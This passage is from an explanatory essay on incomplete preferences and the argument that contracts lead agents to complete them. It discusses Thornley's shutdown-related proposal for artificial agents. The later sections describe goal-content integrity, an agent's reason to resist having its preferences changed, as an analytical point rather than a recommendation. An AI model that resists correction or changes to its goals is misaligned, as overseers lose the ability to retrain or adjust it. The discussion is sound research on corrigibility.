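Others in the discussion replied that irreversibility matters here only because the trade has no chance of being available. Wentworth agreed that this weakens the argument. The agent can still complete its preferences by adding one for a trade it will never be offered, but it will be indifferent between doing so and leaving them incomplete. He also suspected that Thornley's counterexamples work because they use small decision problems, in which most trades never come up. He expected such cases to matter less in a larger world with more opportunities.

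That is plausible for eggs and albums, which people can buy and sell. It is less plausible for someone choosing between two careers. She may make the choice only once, and she can't easily arrange opportunities to switch careers and then return to an improved version of the first.

### Agreeing on the terms

Other contracts besides the one in the second row also improve on keeping. If the agent accepts every A-to-C trade and accepts C-to-B trades with probability q, it scores 2.8 + 0.9q on u₁ and 2.8 - 0.6q on u₂. Both scores are at least as high as they would be without a contract when q is between 2/9 and 1/2. Within that range, the score on u₁ is highest when q is 1/2 and the score on u₂ is highest when q is 2/9.

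If the two functions belong to two people, those people have to bargain over q. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the pair could fail to agree and might then be left with a dominated result. They also note that two people with different beliefs about future offers may not find any probabilities that suit both, although they might use bets or insurance instead. A commenter added that contracts can be expensive to make, and that even people who could both gain from a trade sometimes fail to agree when each has private information, a result known in economics as the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

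These problems are less serious for a single agent torn between an egg and an album. Its two utility functions both describe its own preferences, so there are no separate parties to hide information from each other or break off negotiations. The agent will have gaps between many of the possible contracts, but it can pick one of them at random and still do better than it would without a contract. However, it has to work out the probabilities, and the effort may outweigh the ten cents it stands to gain.

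Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser, which they say is most economists. If those economists are right, someone should be able to arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. Wentworth and Lorell expect that most of the work would be in designing the contracts and persuading people that they would benefit. That work could explain why a group leaves gaps in its preferences even when filling them would be worth something.

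### What one commitment leaves open

A random commitment may not produce the improvement every time. Another commenter considered offers that arrive at random, with C-to-B offers three times as common as A-to-C offers. Under the contract, the agent again accepts every A-to-C trade and a third of the C-to-B trades. Suppose it starts with the egg and gets one A-to-C offer, then one C-to-B offer. Accepting both would leave it with the egg and a dollar, but two thirds of the time it refuses the second and keeps the album. The commenter thought the agent was missing a sure gain and so wasn't yet a utility maximiser.

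But the agent doesn't rank the egg with a dollar above the album, so by its own preferences it loses nothing by stopping at the album. It could also adopt a better contract, under which it trades the album for the egg and a dollar if it gave up the egg to get the album, and otherwise keeps the album. In the commenter's case, it would then always end up with the egg and a dollar.

Wentworth and Lorell claim only that as long as the agent has gaps of the relevant kind, some contract would improve its prospects, so an agent that has made every available improvement no longer has such gaps. They don't claim that their own contract is the best one, and they leave open how an agent with many gaps would choose among the possible completions. They also present the argument as an intuitive sketch that someone else might make rigorous. Their proof for three options does show that neither keeping nor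 tossing is always the best an agent can do. But the further conclusion that the agent will end up with complete preferences rests on the assumptions that it can make contracts freely and that the relevant offers have some chance of coming.

### Reasons to keep a gap

Even if the agent has little reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, it may have no reason to keep them. Agents usually do have a reason to protect their strict preferences. If someone reversed the agent's preference for B (the egg and a dollar) over A (the plain egg), it would later choose the plain egg, which it now considers the worse option. So it should resist the change. Writers on artificial intelligence call this tendency goal-content integrity.

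Thornley admitted in the discussion of the post that the same reasoning doesn't show that the agent would keep gaps in its preferences. If the agent came to prefer the egg to the album, it would take the egg when offered both, and it has no preference against that result now. He called this a serious limitation, because his proposal for keeping artificial agents willing to shut down depends on such gaps.

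Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether rationality requires agents to protect even their ordinary goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. If they are right, the agent may have no special reason to protect either its strict preferences or its gaps. But it would still have a reason to make a contract, since an agent that turns down a useful contract still has the preferences the contract would serve.

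According to Thornley, the decision theorist Tim L. Williamson argues that agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them. Filling a gap can affect how the agent chooses between other options, and some of those choices may look bad by its current preferences. Thornley said a short version of the argument hadn't convinced him.

The painting from earlier sections shows how filling gaps could have this effect. The agent can't rank the painting against the egg or the album, but it prefers a lottery with a 40% chance of the egg and a 60% chance of the album over the painting. If it fills both gaps in favour of the painting, then by independence it must prefer the painting to every lottery between the egg and the album, including that one. Neither change alone goes against a current preference, but together they would make the agent choose the painting over a lottery it now prefers.

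This gives the agent a reason to avoid some ways of filling its gaps, but not a reason to keep every gap. It could settle every comparison using a weighted average of u₁ and u₂, with some weight on each. Since both functions rank the lottery above the painting, so does every average of them. The danger is greater for an agent that fills one gap at a time and can't foresee what its choices will imply.

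An agent may also have a reason to wait if it expects a week with the album on the table to show which prize it really prefers, since settling the matter now could commit it to the wrong one. But waiting helps only if the agent has a hidden ranking and eventually discovers it.

Thornley has suggested training artificial agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, gaps included. Such an agent would have a reason of its own to refuse a contract, though he said he wouldn't want to rely on this. In his 2025 paper, Thornley says that the agents he proposes will have complete preferences in deployment. They lack preferences between runs that end at different times, but almost any real option leaves some chance of the run ending at many different times. Between such options, they maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. If that is right, these agents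 would rarely have a gap to fill when making a choice.
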